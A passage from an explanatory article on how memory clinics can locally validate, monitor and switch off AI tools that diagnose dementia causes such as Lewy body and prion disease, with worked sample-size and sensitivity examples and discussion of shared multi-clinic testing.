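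The referrals also need a reference test, which for Lewy body disease means a spinal tap. A clinic could reduce the number of spinal taps by testing everyone the tool flags and a random sample of the others. Suppose the tool flags 200 of 2,000 patients, and 85 of them have the disease. The clinic then tests 300 of the 1,800 unflagged patients and finds three more cases. Since it tested one in six of the unflagged patients, the tool missed about 18 cases, and its estimated sensitivity is 85 ÷ 103, or 83%. This takes 500 spinal taps instead of 2,000, but because the estimate of missed cases is based on only three patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

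The tool passes if the local results are consistent with the published ones and good enough for the decision chosen in step 1. It fails if accuracy is clearly lower than published, or if so many scans produce no result that the published figures no longer apply to the clinic's patients.

### Steps 9 and 10: use, monitoring and stopping

Step 9 is to test how clinicians use the advice, including when it is wrong. Each clinician records a diagnosis before and after seeing the output, and the tool passes if clearly more diagnoses change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. It fails if clinicians become more confident but no more accurate, as in PredictND.

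The way software presents its results can also reduce its benefit. Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Radiology*, warn that tools can add to radiologists' mental workload or fit badly into their routine. Eric Topol of Scripps Research and Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard argue for clearly separating the work of AI systems from that of radiologists. Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) that radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence". Separate roles would avoid some of the problems of mixing the two judgments, but the AI would have to be reliable enough to do its part alone, and no tool has evidence of that for diagnosing the causes of dementia.

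Step 10 is to agree on a written plan for monitoring the tool and a rule for switching it off before anyone relies on it. The plan should name the person responsible, the measurements and the limits. For example, a clinic that expects 85% sensitivity for Lewy body dementia could suspend the tool if it misses seven or more of 20 patients with confirmed disease. Under this rule, the clinic would suspend the tool about 2% of the time if its sensitivity were still 85%, and about 75% of the time if its sensitivity had fallen to 60%.

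At 5% prevalence, a clinic needs about 400 referrals to collect 20 confirmed patients, so it also needs faster warnings. It can track the share of patients the tool flags each month and the share of scans it can't process. It should also keep a fixed set of local cases and rerun them after every software update, new scanner or change of laboratory test, because any of these could suddenly make a model inaccurate. The difference in p-tau217 levels between Florida and ADNI would have done this if Liang and colleagues hadn't rescaled the measurements. A monitoring plan that relies on staff to report errors will fail, because nobody notices most missed diagnoses of Lewy body disease.

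### Would these checks keep useful tools out?

These checks face a strong objection. Four years of silent running is longer than many software versions last, and small clinics could never finish it. Meanwhile, doctors still miss Lewy body dementia, which specialists at NACC centers recognized in only 41% of the people who had it. A tool with 60% sensitivity and few false alarms could help patients now, even if nobody knew its accuracy to within 7 points. Requiring better evidence for the tool than for doctors also protects current practice, however poor it is.

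Clinics can overcome much of the objection by testing together. If ten clinics each contributed 200 consecutive referrals, they would have 2,000 in total, and a clinic with 500 new patients a year would see its 200 in about five months. The ITU/WHO Focus Group on AI for Health has already drawn up a standard benchmark for dementia AI that uses real-world brain imaging and genetic data. BRAINIAC's clinics could also run a shared test, but at a prevalence of 5%, 1,700 patients would include only about 85 with Lewy body dementia, and perhaps fewer in clinics that look for early risk.

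Each clinic would still need a short silent run of its own. With about ten Lewy body patients per clinic, each clinic's margin of error would be about 22 percentage points. The run would be enough to reveal a tool that fails completely on one hospital's scanner, but not a moderate drop in accuracy.

A clinic can get some of the benefit sooner by introducing the tool in stages. After the shared test and the short local run, the clinic could let the tool suggest an extra test, but not cancel one or start a treatment. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary spinal tap, which is unpleasant but less harmful than months on the wrong drug. The clinic could widen the tool's role as results from those extra tests accumulated. The ARIA panel similarly supported software despite imperfect evidence, on the condition that a radiologist still read every scan.

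Shared testing won't work for the rarest causes. Prion disease accounts for about 0.5% of the dementia patients in the Boston University dataset, so finding 100 cases would take about 20,000 referred dementia patients. National centers that confirm these diagnoses could assemble enough cases to measure sensitivity, and ordinary memory clinics could measure the false alarm rate. Until someone does this, a clinic should hide a tool's prion score or treat it only as a reminder to consider the disease.
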